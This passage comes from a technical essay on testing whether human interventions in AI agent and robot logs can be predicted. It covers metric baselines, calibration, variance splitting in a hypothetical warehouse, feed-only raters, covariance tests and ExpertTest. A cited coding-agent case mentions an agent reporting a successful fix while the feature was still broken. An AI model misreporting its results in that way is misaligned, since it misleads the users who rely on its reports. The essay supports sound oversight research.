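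The abstract reports that accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4%. These figures are percentage points, measured against the same models before fine-tuning, which were correct at only 24% and 18% of steps. Always answering "no intervention" would have improved accuracy more than fine-tuning did for one of the two models and by the same amount for the other. Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since the published scores imply that LLaVA 8B, the smaller model, initially gave neither of the permitted answers at most of the intervention steps.

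Accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at detecting interventions. When the researchers gave Claude 4 Sonnet two worked examples, its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 74.9%, but its recall halved and its F1 fell from 0.231 to 0.160. The model predicted interventions less often, which tends to raise accuracy when interventions are rare.

F1 is more informative here, but it needs its own baseline. Predicting an intervention at every step scores 0.257, so an F1 of 0.302 is a small improvement. This baseline rises with the share of steps that have interventions, so F1 scores from logs with different shares are not directly comparable.

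### The timing score

The web-agent study also measured whether predictions came at the right step. For each real intervention, its Perfect Timing Score is:

PTS = σ(*C* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) / σ(1), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is 1 if the model predicted an intervention at the correct step and 0 otherwise. The sum covers false alarms before that step, and *d* is how many steps too early each one came. A correct prediction with no earlier false alarms scores 1. One false alarm lowers the score to 0.94 if it came one step early and to 0.42 if three steps early.

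According to this formula, a model that never predicts an intervention would score σ(0) / σ(1) = 0.68. The study reports a score of 0 for such a model, so the actual calculation must treat missed interventions differently, and anyone using the score should check the code.

The fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude scored 0.293, while always predicting an intervention scored 0.151. With 37 interventions, the small difference between Gemma and Claude could easily be due to chance. The score doesn't count false alarms after the last intervention in a session, so it can't replace precision.

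### What the low F1 can mean

An F1 of 0.302 may fall short of 1 partly because of chance in the users' decisions, so it does not show that hidden cues caused most of the interventions. If the same situation sometimes leads to an intervention and sometimes doesn't, even a model with the exact probabilities has to miss interventions or raise false alarms. In the warehouse, the highest possible F1 from the camera is 0.42, which a model reaches by predicting a stop on every cluttered path.

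The small amount of data is another possible cause. The training set had only around 150 interventions, and the test set had 37. If we treat the test steps as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma's recall runs from about 11% to 37%. A learning curve on CowCorpus would help show how much the result could improve with more data.

**Differing users.** The researchers sorted users into four styles according to how often they intervened, how many steps they took themselves, how late they stepped in and how often they handed control back:

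- *Takeover* users rarely stepped in, but usually finished the task themselves when they did.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- *Hands-off* users let the agent work almost entirely alone.
- *Collaborative* users stepped in selectively, earlier than the others, and returned control.

They then fine-tuned a separate model for each style except Hands-off. Each model generally gave the best timing score for its own style, which suggests that differences between users matter. The exception was Takeover, for which the Hands-on model did better, possibly because the Takeover group had only 11 intervention steps out of 131 to learn from. To pick the right model for a new user, a system would first have to observe how that person behaves.

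The researchers excluded the Hands-off group from training and testing because it contained no interventions. This makes sense for a system that decides when to ask for help, but it removes useful evidence from a test for hidden cues. All participants did the same ten standard tasks, and if one user stops the agent on a page where another lets it continue, the page alone can't explain the decision. Excluding Hands-off users also raises the base rate of interventions and leaves out any false alarms the model would raise for those users.

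Participants said that they often left out details, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent choose something else. The preference already existed, but the agent had no access to it. Participants also had up to three attempts at each task and submitted only one. Some reported stopping the agent in advance because they remembered an earlier failure. If the submitted session was a second attempt, that memory was a cue hidden from the agent.

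Other studies suggest that knowing a user's preferences can make corrections easier to predict. In *TellOnce* (2026), a simulated user with access to a real person's preference profile judged when that person would correct an agent. Its F1 averaged 0.906 across five researchers. Corrections made up 45% of the cases, so always predicting a correction would score about 0.62, a much easier baseline than in CowCorpus.

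Preferences don't fully determine how a person replies, though. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from recordings of real people working with coding agents. The simulator had a list of what each person wanted and what had prompted each request, but its replies still scored only 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. The score covers wording and style as well as content, so it is weak evidence of whether the simulator would have intervened at the right moment.

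Reading individual cases can help a tester form a hypothesis. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a README file and interrupted when the agent began running installation commands. The request and the commands were both in the agent's history, so a good model could have predicted the interruption. In another session, the agent reported a successful fix, but the user saw that the feature was still broken and sent a screenshot. The agent may have had no way to see the problem before it received the screenshot.

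A model with a low F1 can still be useful. The web-agent researchers built a browser extension that asked for help only when one of their models expected an intervention. Sixteen participants rated it 36.8% higher on average than the earlier agent. But the study did not include an extension that asked equally often at random moments, so participants may have preferred the new one only because it interrupted them less.

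### Predicting failures instead of interventions

Many related models predict when an agent will fail, which differs from predicting when a human will intervene, because an overseer may miss a failure or step in when nothing is wrong. In one early example, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a model to steer and set the speed of a car from video. They counted a failure whenever the model's output differed too much from what the human driver did. A second model predicted whether any failure would occur within the next two seconds.

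Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part and the failure predictor on another, and tested both on the last. The driving model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data, so a failure predictor trained there would underestimate how often the model fails on new data. The same problem arises if a tester recalculates the proposed actions in an intervention log with a policy trained on that log.

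To evaluate the predictor, the researchers let the human drive whenever it predicted trouble, up to a fixed share of the time. The baseline handed over to the human at regular intervals. With the human driving 10% of the time, the safety gain over the baseline was 6.9% when a difference of 5 degrees in steering or 2 km/h in speed counted as a failure, and 52.5% when the limits were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The researchers suggest that noise in the recordings had too much influence under the strict definition, so a low score can come from noisy labels.

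The driving model failed particularly often at intersections, partly because it did not know where the driver was going. A failure predictor can therefore score well by recognising intersections, without knowing the destination.

Later methods often have to work without examples of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that collecting them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Its system uses no failure data and raises an alarm only when two warning scores both pass their thresholds. Such scores can be features in an intervention model, but they don't measure how predictable the overseer is.

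The tester should also check whether a person or a rule triggered each intervention. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes systems in which an operator decides from systems with an explicit rule, for example one based on disagreement among several copies of a policy. If a rule used only the robot's observation, a model can in principle predict its interventions perfectly. The tester should analyze these rows separately because they contain no information about a human overseer.

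*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an intervention F1 of 0.79 for coding agents, far above the figures for CowCorpus. But a language model following written guidelines produced most of the labels, and the people who checked them rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. The researchers also favoured decisive moments over a sample of all steps. Both choices make prediction easier, because the labeller is more consistent and the cases are clearer.

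The labeller had also seen what happened after each action, which the predictor could not see. The high F1 is therefore an example of good predictions made without all the information the labeller had.

The same study shows that a small difference in F1 can affect how many problems an agent solves. One version of the predictor, trained without the help of a model that knew the outcomes, had an F1 of 0.73. The coding agent solved 17 of 50 problems when supervised by this version and 22 when supervised by the full version. Zhao and colleagues found that the weaker version raised fewer false alarms but missed more needed interventions. They argue that an agent can often recover from a false alarm, whereas it carries out an error that the predictor misses.

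### Rankings and probabilities

Precision, recall and F1 depend on the probability threshold for predicting an intervention. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of moments without an intervention that the model flags, as the threshold changes. The area is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random intervention than to a random moment without one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), AUC has the advantages of needing no fixed threshold and being robust when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

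AUC doesn't depend on how rare interventions are, so a predictor can have a good AUC and still raise many false alarms. When interventions are rare, the tester should also report precision and recall at a realistic threshold, or the area under the precision-recall curve.

Mixing different groups can also inflate AUC. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigned the same difficulty to every task and still reached an AUC of 0.715, because some agents were stronger than others. In an intervention log, a model could similarly score well above 0.5 just by identifying a cautious overseer.

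To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task:

Within-task AUC = Σ (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / Σ (successes × failures)

Both sums include only tasks with at least one success and one failure. The fine-tuned language model scored 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.51). A tester can calculate the same measure for each overseer by comparing their interventions with moments when that person let the agent continue.

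AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the overseer intervenes in about 30% of the moments to which the model gives a probability of 30%. Suppose a model for the warehouse doubles the correct probabilities, to 12.8% on clear paths and 66% on cluttered ones. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change. But the log loss rises to 0.380, worse than always predicting the base rate, and the residuals average −0.117 instead of zero.

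Techniques for balancing the data can cause this kind of error. Pakdamanian and colleagues, for example, generated artificial examples of the less common outcomes. This can help a classifier detect rare events, but it tends to make the classifier overestimate their probability. For a test that relies on residuals, the tester should leave the proportions unchanged or correct the probabilities afterwards.

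Log loss is the most useful main score for rare interventions, reported with the log loss from always predicting the base rate and a calibration check on the test data. AUC within each overseer is a good second measure, while accuracy adds little. Precision and recall matter most if the model will raise alarms.

### The best possible score in the warehouse

The 512 stops on clear paths and 660 on cluttered ones, out of 10,000 warehouse moments, leave 7,488 clear-path moments and 1,340 cluttered ones in which the robot continues. A model with access only to the camera can do no better than to rank every cluttered path above every clear one. To find its AUC, the tester compares a random stop with a random moment in which the robot continued:

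- Correct ranking, with the stop on a cluttered path and the other moment on a clear one: 0.563 × 0.848 = 0.48
- Tie, with both on the same kind of path: 0.563 × 0.152 + 0.437 × 0.848 = 0.46
- AUC: 0.48 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.71

If the model also received the alarm, it could rank moments with an alarm highest, then cluttered paths without an alarm, then clear paths without one. The best possible scores would be:

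| | Base rate only | Robot's observation | Observation and alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Log loss | 0.361 | 0.317 | 0.207 |
| Highest accuracy | 88.3% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Highest F1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

An AUC of 0.71 is the highest possible here from the camera data, but a tester might suspect a poor model and spend weeks trying to improve it. With a real log, the tester would not have the last column, but would see that the larger models and the additional data all gave about the same score. If a new model then reached 0.80 on a large test set, the tester should look for leakage.

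## Separating hidden information from human noise

Even a model that has reached the best possible score in the warehouse leaves most of the variation in the stops unexplained. On a real log, the unexplained part can come from five sources:

- A hidden cue, such as the forklift alarm.
- Overseer noise, meaning lapses, reaction-time jitter and close calls that the same person would decide differently on another day.
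- Differences between overseers. One person stops the robot at the first sign of clutter, while another lets it try.
- The overseer's changing expectations of the agent. Someone who has just watched the robot hit a shelf will probably step in sooner.
- Something in the observation that the intervention model misses.

### Splitting the variance

An intervention is recorded as 0 or 1, so its variance is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the overall rate. In the warehouse this is 0.1172 × 0.8828 = 0.1035. To split this figure, write the distance of each decision from the average in two steps, with *O* standing for the observation and the proposed action together:

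*I* − E[*I*] = (E[*I* | *O*] − E[*I*]) + (*I* − E[*I* | *O*])

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the law of total variance. The cross term disappears because the second bracket averages to zero for every value of *O*:

Var(*I*) = Var(E[*I* | *O*]) + E[Var(*I* | *O*)]

The observation explains the first term. Applying the law again to the second term, within each observation, separates the hidden cue *Z* from the noise:

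E[Var(*I* | *O*)] = E[Var(E[*I* | *O*, *Z*] | *O*)] + E[Var(*I* | *O*, *Z*)]

In the warehouse the three parts are:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.80 × 0.20 × (0.330 − 0.064)² | 0.0113 | 10.9% |
| Alarm | 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.80 × 0.88² + 0.20 × 0.60²) | 0.0328 | 31.7% |
| Noise | 0.05 × 0.09 + 0.76 × 0.0196 + 0.19 × 0.21 | 0.0593 | 57.3% |

In the second row, 0.88 and 0.60 are how much the alarm raises the probability of a stop on clear and cluttered paths, respectively. The third row is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over moments with an alarm, clear paths without one, and cluttered paths without one. About two-thirds of the noise comes from cluttered paths without an alarm.

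The camera leaves 89% of the variance unexplained. Attributing all of it to hidden information would overstate the alarm's effect almost threefold.

### When the model misses part of the observation

The table assumes that the intervention model has the exact probabilities. If *p*(*O*) is the true probability and *m*(*O*) is the model's estimate, the mean squared residual has an extra part:

E[(*I* − *m*(*O*))²] = E[(*p*(*O*) − *m*(*O*))²] + hidden-cue part + noise part

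Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a way to judge how large this extra part is. They compare the model's error with that of a naive rule and that of the best possible rule for the same features:

Completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best possible error)

Suppose a model for the warehouse predicts a 9.1% chance of intervention on clear paths and 22.4% on cluttered ones, halfway between the base rate and the correct figures. It explains 8.2% of the variance. No model using only the camera could explain more than 10.9%, so this one is 75% complete.

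To estimate the best possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues group all cases with identical features and predict each group's average outcome in the training data. By this standard, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, even though its predictions had a large average error. The best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. They conclude that low completeness is a reason to look for new patterns in the same features, and high completeness a reason to look for new features. For an intervention log, this measure could help in choosing whether to improve the model or search for a hidden cue.

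This lookup needs many cases with identical features, and camera images almost never repeat. A tester can group moments by a few coarse features, such as the type of path and the time since the robot last made progress, but this gives the best score for those features only. The tester can instead use the score at which the strongest models level off. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this can understate the best achievable score, because those models may be incomplete too.

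*Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which captures a model's flexibility by testing how well it can fit synthetic data. Flexibility is useful in a model used only to estimate the best possible score, though it is a weakness in a theory of human behaviour.

Even with a complete model, the tester can't tell how much of the remaining error is noise. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides prediction error into irreducible error, which depends only on the task and its inputs, and learning error, which also depends on the learning approach. The alarm and the noise both contribute to irreducible error, so the tester needs either a second person's judgement or a recording of the cue to separate them.

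### Two overseers judging the same moments

If two people on the warehouse floor judge the same moments independently, they both hear the alarm, but they don't share each other's lapses. Any tendency to stop the robot together, beyond what the camera view predicts, therefore comes from something they both noticed. In 10,000 moments:

| Path | Both stop | Expected from the camera view alone | Excess |
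|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (8,000 moments) | 327 | 0.064² × 8,000 = 33 | 294 |
| Cluttered (2,000 moments) | 252 | 0.330² × 2,000 = 218 | 34 |

The excess is 328 out of 10,000, or 0.0328, which equals the alarm's part of the variance. In general, if both overseers have the same probability *p*(*O*, *Z*) of stepping in, they both do so with probability *p*(*O*, *Z*)². Averaging this over the hidden cue and subtracting the square of the average probability gives the variance that the cue causes:

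E[Cov(*I*₁, *I*₂ | *O*)] = E[Var(*p*(*O*, *Z*) | *O*)]

To collect such data, each person can have a button that the other cannot see, with only the first person's button connected to the robot. The comparison has to pause once the robot stops, because the second person then knows what the first decided. If the second person would have pressed half a second later, they would wrongly count as having let the robot continue. Recordings paused at fixed moments avoid this problem, but they have to include the sound and anything else a person on the floor would notice.

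The calculation assumes that, in any given situation, the two overseers' errors are independent. Suppose the overseers work in soundproof offices, where no alarm can affect them, but the second can see the first and copies the first one's decision 10% of the time. Their decisions would have a covariance of 0.0058 even with no hidden cue. A startling noise or a lunch bell that both people heard would also raise the covariance.

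The covariance is too low if the two overseers respond differently to the cue. It would be zero if the second overseer could not hear the alarm. If only one overseer has a telephone, the stops it causes count as noise in this comparison, which helps to distinguish the telephone from the alarm. Determining whether a shared cue is related to harm requires data on outcomes.

Most studies of raters report their agreement or Cohen's kappa instead of this covariance. The two warehouse overseers would agree in 88% of moments, with a kappa of 0.43. Similarly, two coders who sorted incidents in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) agreed in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.47. Most of those incidents involved no stop, and Perez warns that kappa understates agreement when one category is so common.

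For two overseers with the same probabilities and independent errors, however, kappa is the share of the variance that the observation and the shared cues explain together. Here, the camera explains 10.9% and the alarm 31.7%. The tester has to subtract the camera's share to find the alarm's, so a high kappa alone is not evidence of a hidden cue.

### Feed-only raters

A weak intervention model can make a visible cue look hidden. If the tester multiplies the two overseers' residuals and averages the products, the average includes the model's error as well as the part due to the hidden cue. For example, with a model that predicts the base rate at every moment, the average would be 0.0442 instead of 0.0328.

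A *feed-only rater* is a person who judges the same moments while seeing only what the agent saw, with the same history and cut-off time. If these raters reproduce decisions that the model failed to predict, the observation contained the information and the model did not use it.

Suppose the warehouse has no alarm, but in 5% of moments a worker raises an arm in front of the camera and the overseer reacts exactly as to the alarm. The intervention model recognises only clear and cluttered paths. Its residuals would look the same as before, but a feed-only rater would see the arm. The average product of residuals from two people then helps to tell the possible explanations apart:

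| What causes the extra stops | Two overseers on the floor | One overseer and one feed-only rater |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that the robot cannot hear | 0.0328 | 0 |
| A raised arm that the model misses | 0.0328 | 0.0328 |
| A telephone that only one overseer answers | 0 | 0 |

The tester calculates the residuals by subtracting each person's average rate for that kind of path, because the feed-only rater may be more or less cautious than the overseer.

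*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a case in which people could reproduce an overseer's decisions. A language-model agent received a one-line request and a list of three items, and had to either act or ask a question. The overseer was a rule that had access to the correct answer and intervened when, for example, the agent asked an unnecessary question. Human annotators who judged episodes blind agreed with the rule almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.97. The experiment used requests designed to be either clearly ambiguous or clearly unambiguous, so most real decisions would be harder to reproduce.

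A failure to reproduce the overseer's decisions is weaker evidence, because people with identical information often disagree. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students read 156 descriptions of actions that an AI agent was about to take, such as deleting a file, and judged whether it should go ahead, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.543 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on the four-way choice was 0.437.

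Agreement can be much lower when raters also have to choose when to intervene. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators read the record of a coding agent's 56 actions and mark where someone should have interrupted it. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, but there was no action that all three marked. Alpha was 0.047, barely above chance. The study covers only one run, and its scoring counts a mark one action late as a complete miss, so the annotators may have agreed better on roughly where the trouble was.

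In both studies the annotators worked from the same material, so their disagreement came from noise or from differences between people. A tester should therefore compare raters who see only the agent's feed with each other as well as with the overseer. If these raters agree well with each other but not with the overseer, it is more plausible that the overseer used a cue missing from the feed, although the overseer may instead apply a different standard when a real robot is at stake.

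Feed-only raters should not know what was happening at the site that day. General knowledge, such as what a forklift can do, is harmless because it doesn't vary from one moment to the next. But a rater who knew that a delivery was due at ten o'clock would have information the test is meant to exclude.

Using language models as the raters would be cheaper, but their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Pochampally put the same decisions to ten models in five equivalent formats. Changing the format shifted how often a model chose to act by between 4.2 and 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In Modgil's study, one small model never recommended an interruption. If a language model fails to reproduce the overseer's decisions, that is weak evidence that a person couldn't.

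### Refitting with another sensor or a longer history

If the warehouse has sound recordings, the tester can add them to the inputs, refit the intervention model and compare the two versions on the same test moments. With a perfect record of the alarm, the share of variance the model explains rises from 10.9% to 42.7%. Recordings are often incomplete, so the gain is a minimum estimate of how much the alarm matters. If the recorder missed half of the alarms at random, the gain would be 15.5 percentage points instead of 31.7.

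The new input, like all the others, has to end before the overseer's decision. Otherwise a microphone may record the overseer shouting at the robot. Better predictions with the new input also don't prove that the original observation lacked the information. A microphone might record wheels scraping over debris that the camera also showed, and the model may predict better because the sound is easier to use. Feed-only raters can help rule this out.

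A longer history works in the same way. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding that people step in after a stall into a simple rule. The probability of an intervention takes one value, *α*, if progress over the last *k* steps falls below a threshold *δ*, and another value, *β*, if it does not:

Stalled if *V*(*sₜ*) − *V*(*sₜ₋ₖ*) < *δ*

*V* measures how promising a state is for completing the task. The researchers obtained it from a separately trained reference policy and chose *k* and *δ* to fit the human data. They then ranked six learning algorithms by how well each performed with simulated interventions. This rule produced exactly the same ranking as real people's interventions, while random interventions and a rule based only on the current action did not. The result supports the rule only indirectly, since a rule can rank algorithms correctly without predicting individual interventions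 well.

Without such a reference policy, a tester can use a simpler measure, such as the time since the robot last moved closer to its goal. If adding this measure improves the intervention model's predictions and the policy received the same history, the model had missed something in the observation. If the policy received only the latest frame, the stall was a cue hidden from it, and a longer memory may be enough to fix the problem.

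### Overseer identity and changing expectations

Refitting the model with the overseer's identity as an input shows how much of the apparent noise comes from differences between people. Suppose two overseers take turns at random in the warehouse. On a cluttered path without an alarm, one stops the robot 10% of the time and the other 50%. The average is still 30%, so the combined log has the same rates as before, but adding identity raises the explained share from 10.9% to 17.9%, accounting for 7 percentage points that had counted as noise.

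If one overseer always works at night and forklifts mostly run at night, the estimated effect of that overseer's identity will include the effect of the alarm. Rotating overseers across shifts and sites avoids this. People can differ in more than caution, as the web users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* did, so the model should let the effect of other features, such as clutter, vary from person to person.

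**The overseer's mental model.** Even a single overseer can change over time. *MILE*, a method for training robots from interventions, describes the decision to step in with this formula:

P(*I* = 1 | *s*, *aₕ*) = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *aₕ*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a′*)] − *c*)

*Q* is the value of taking an action in state *s*, *aₕ* is what the person would do, and *a′* is what the person expects the robot to do. The constant *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. People step in when their own action seems better than the one they expect from the robot by clearly more than *c*.

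For example, suppose a robot is moving towards a glass jar. Breaking the jar is 4 units worse than passing it safely, and the overseer can prevent any collision by taking over, which takes 2 units of effort. An overseer who thinks the robot has a 10% chance of hitting the jar will step in with probability Φ(0.4 − 2), or 5%. If the overseer thinks the chance of a collision is 50%, the probability of stepping in rises to 50%, and at 90% it rises to 95%. The robot's observation and action are the same in each case, so a model that isn't given the overseer's estimate can learn only an average of these probabilities.

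*MILE* learns this expectation from the log, together with the robot's policy. Ten people tested the method by supervising a robot arm that had to put a block through a hole, and they intervened in 30 to 40% of cases. The formula predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention. The study doesn't show that the mental model caused the improvement, because the formula also includes the value of each action. The formula also leaves out history and assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

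*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) measured expectations more directly. Participants worked online with a robot that was clearing a table, and they could step in and move an object themselves. The researchers asked them how much they trusted the robot and used the data to model how trust changed and how people acted. A tester can ask overseers at regular intervals how likely the robot is to manage without help, and add the answers to the model. The number of failures each overseer has seen so far is easier to collect and can be used instead.

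The calendar date is a poor substitute for a measure of people's changing expectations, because the agent and its tasks change over time too. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that people gave the coding agent Claude Code more autonomy as they gained experience. The report attributes the steady increase to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. A tester should compare interventions within one version of the policy and on similar tasks before attributing a trend to changing expectations.

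### Testing a recorded cue

If the log records a possible cue that the policy never received, such as the site, the hour or a sound recording, the tester can check directly whether interventions depend on that cue after accounting for the observation. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test can work without further assumptions when the observation is continuous. If a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time in every case where the null hypothesis holds, it can detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time.

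Their *generalised covariance measure*, or GCM, assumes that two models predict well enough, which a tester can at least investigate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the intervention residual at each moment, *rᵢ* = *Iᵢ* − *m*(*Oᵢ*).
2. Train a second model, *h*, to predict the cue *C* from the same observation, and compute the cue's residual, *qᵢ* = *Cᵢ* − *h*(*Oᵢ*).
3. Multiply the two residuals, *Rᵢ* = *rᵢqᵢ*.
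4. Divide the average product by its standard error: *T* = mean(*R*) / (sd(*R*) / √*n*).

If the null hypothesis holds, *T* approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so it falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

In the warehouse, the alarm is equally likely on every kind of path, so *h* is always 0.05. On a clear path, the possible products are:

| | Overseer stops the robot | Robot continues |
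|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 0.936 × 0.95 = 0.889 | −0.064 × 0.95 = −0.061 |
| **No alarm** | 0.936 × −0.05 = −0.047 | −0.064 × −0.05 = 0.003 |

Averaged over all moments and both kinds of path, the product is 0.0391. With 1,000 independent moments, the standard error is about 0.0056 and *T* is about 7, which is strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

The second model protects against mistakes in the first. Suppose the possible cue is the aisle, and aisle 3 is more cluttered than the others. An intervention model that underestimates the effect of clutter will have high residuals in aisle 3, and comparing average residuals by aisle would wrongly suggest a hidden cue. Subtracting *h* removes the part of the aisle's identity that is predictable from the camera images.

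Shah and Peters show that the product of the two models' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages, has to shrink faster than 1/*n*. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, which is a fairly mild requirement. They usually recommend fitting the models on the same data as the test, but a large neural network can memorise those data, so it is safer to compute its residuals on held-out episodes.

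The standard error also assumes that moments are independent, but neighbouring rows of a log are correlated. The tester can add up the products within each episode and calculate the standard error from how much these totals vary between episodes.

The same formula gives a standard error for the two-overseer covariance if the second overseer's residual replaces the cue's. With 1,000 independent moments judged by both overseers, the estimate of 0.0328 would have a standard error of about 0.0059.

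A cue with several values needs several columns, for example one per site. Shah and Peters calculate *T* for each column, take the largest absolute value and compare it with simulated values that reflect how the columns are related. This avoids the false alarms that come from testing many columns separately at the 5% level. For the hour of day, the tester might use a column for each part of the day, but must choose the divisions before looking at the data.

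The GCM can miss a cue that makes interventions more likely in some situations and less likely in others. Suppose 80% of paths are clear and 20% are cluttered, and a horn raises the probability of a stop by 5 percentage points on clear paths but lowers it by 20 points on cluttered ones. The average effect is 0.80 × 0.05 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0, so even a huge log would not help the GCM detect the horn. Testing each kind of path separately would reveal its effect.

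*The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) describes this limitation and discusses an alternative, the projected covariance measure, which tests whether the average of one variable depends in any way on another once the observation is known. An intervention is either 0 or 1, so its average determines its whole distribution, and testing the average is equivalent to testing the full null hypothesis. The projected measure can in principle detect the horn, but a real log may contain too few horn blasts.

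A large *T* for the hour may reflect something that changes with the hour, such as forklift deliveries, the lighting or the person on duty, rather than the overseer reacting to the clock. The tester can add the overseer's identity to both models and run the test again. If *T* stays large, it would be sensible to check the delivery schedule next.

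## Testing whether the unexplained part is related to outcomes

The tests in the previous section can show that an overseer reacted to something the robot could not sense, but not whether that thing was related to danger. If two overseers both stop the robot when a lunch bell rings, the pattern is the same as if they had both stopped it for a forklift alarm, but only the alarm biases a learner's estimate of harm.

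To tell the two apart, a tester needs an outcome *Y* for each moment, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not. The tester then checks whether the overseer's decision helps predict harm among moments that looked the same to the robot.

### How ExpertTest works

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test called ExpertTest for people who make predictions, such as doctors. The null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same features *X*, the expert's prediction *Ŷ* is unrelated to the outcome:

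*Y* ⟂ *Ŷ* | *X*

In an intervention log, the features are the agent's observation *O* and proposed action *A*, and the intervention *I* replaces the prediction. The hypothesis becomes *Y* ⟂ *I* | (*O*, *A*). If this is false and the intervention did not itself change the outcome *Y*, the overseer knew something about harm that no model could extract from the observation.

The test has five steps:

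1. Find the two cases with the most similar features and make them a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are *L* pairs.
2. Calculate the loss of the human decisions, for example the share of cases in which the person intervened without need or failed to intervene before harm.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human decisions and leave the features and outcomes where they are.
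4. Recalculate the loss. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to get *K* reshuffled datasets, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of reshuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one, deciding ties by a coin toss. This share, *τ*, is in effect the p-value.

If two moments look identical to the robot and the overseer has no other information about harm, each decision was equally likely to fall on either moment. Swapping their decisions should then raise the loss as often as it lowers it. If nearly every reshuffled dataset has a higher loss than the real one, the overseer's decisions matched the outcomes better than chance would explain.

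When decisions and outcomes are both yes-or-no, a swap changes the loss only if the two moments in a pair differ in both. Where only one moment led to harm, a swap adds a missed danger and a needless stop if the overseer intervened only at the harmful moment, and removes one of each if the overseer intervened only at the harmless one. The p-value depends only on how many pairs of each kind there are, so it stays the same however the tester weighs missed dangers against needless stops.

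An expert can have useful extra information and still predict badly. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who used a variable that an algorithm lacked, but whose average squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33). At the 5% level, ExpertTest rejected the null hypothesis in 94% of the simulated datasets. When they included the extra variable in the pairing, so that the expert no longer had any extra information, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 3%.

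### Choosing the number of pairs

More pairs make a real effect easier to detect. In another simulation by Alur and colleagues, the expert was right in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The test detected this expertise about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40.

However, the closest pairs come first, so each additional pair tends to be less alike. A difference in the observations can then produce a false alarm. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false alarm at level *α* has this upper bound:

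P(*τ* ≤ *α*) ≤ *α* + [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1)

The last term comes from using a limited number of reshuffled datasets. The middle term depends on the worst pair. For a pair in which the overseer stopped the robot once, let *p* be the probability of a stop at that moment and *p′* the probability at the other moment, both given the observation. Then:

*r* = *p*(1 − *p′*) / [(1 − *p*)*p′*], and *ε* is the largest value of |1/(1 + *r*) − 1/2| in any pair

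If the observations in every pair are identical, *r* is 1 and *ε* is 0, so with *α* at 5% and 1,000 reshuffled datasets, the bound is 5.1%. But if the worst of 100 pairs has stop probabilities of 6.4% and 7.0%, *r* is 0.908, *ε* is 0.024 and the middle term is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰ = 0.91, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The true rate may be much lower, because the formula treats every pair as if it were as bad as the worst.

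But false alarms can be very common. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous features and no hidden information. When they forced all the cases into 250 pairs, the test raised a false alarm in every run.

This makes ExpertTest hard to use with camera images, which are almost never identical. A tester can instead pair moments to which the intervention model assigned nearly the same probability. A low p-value then shows that the overseer knew something the model did not capture, though it may still have been visible in the image. Another option is to use the generalised covariance measure from the previous section, with harm in place of the recorded cue.

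### The emergency-department study

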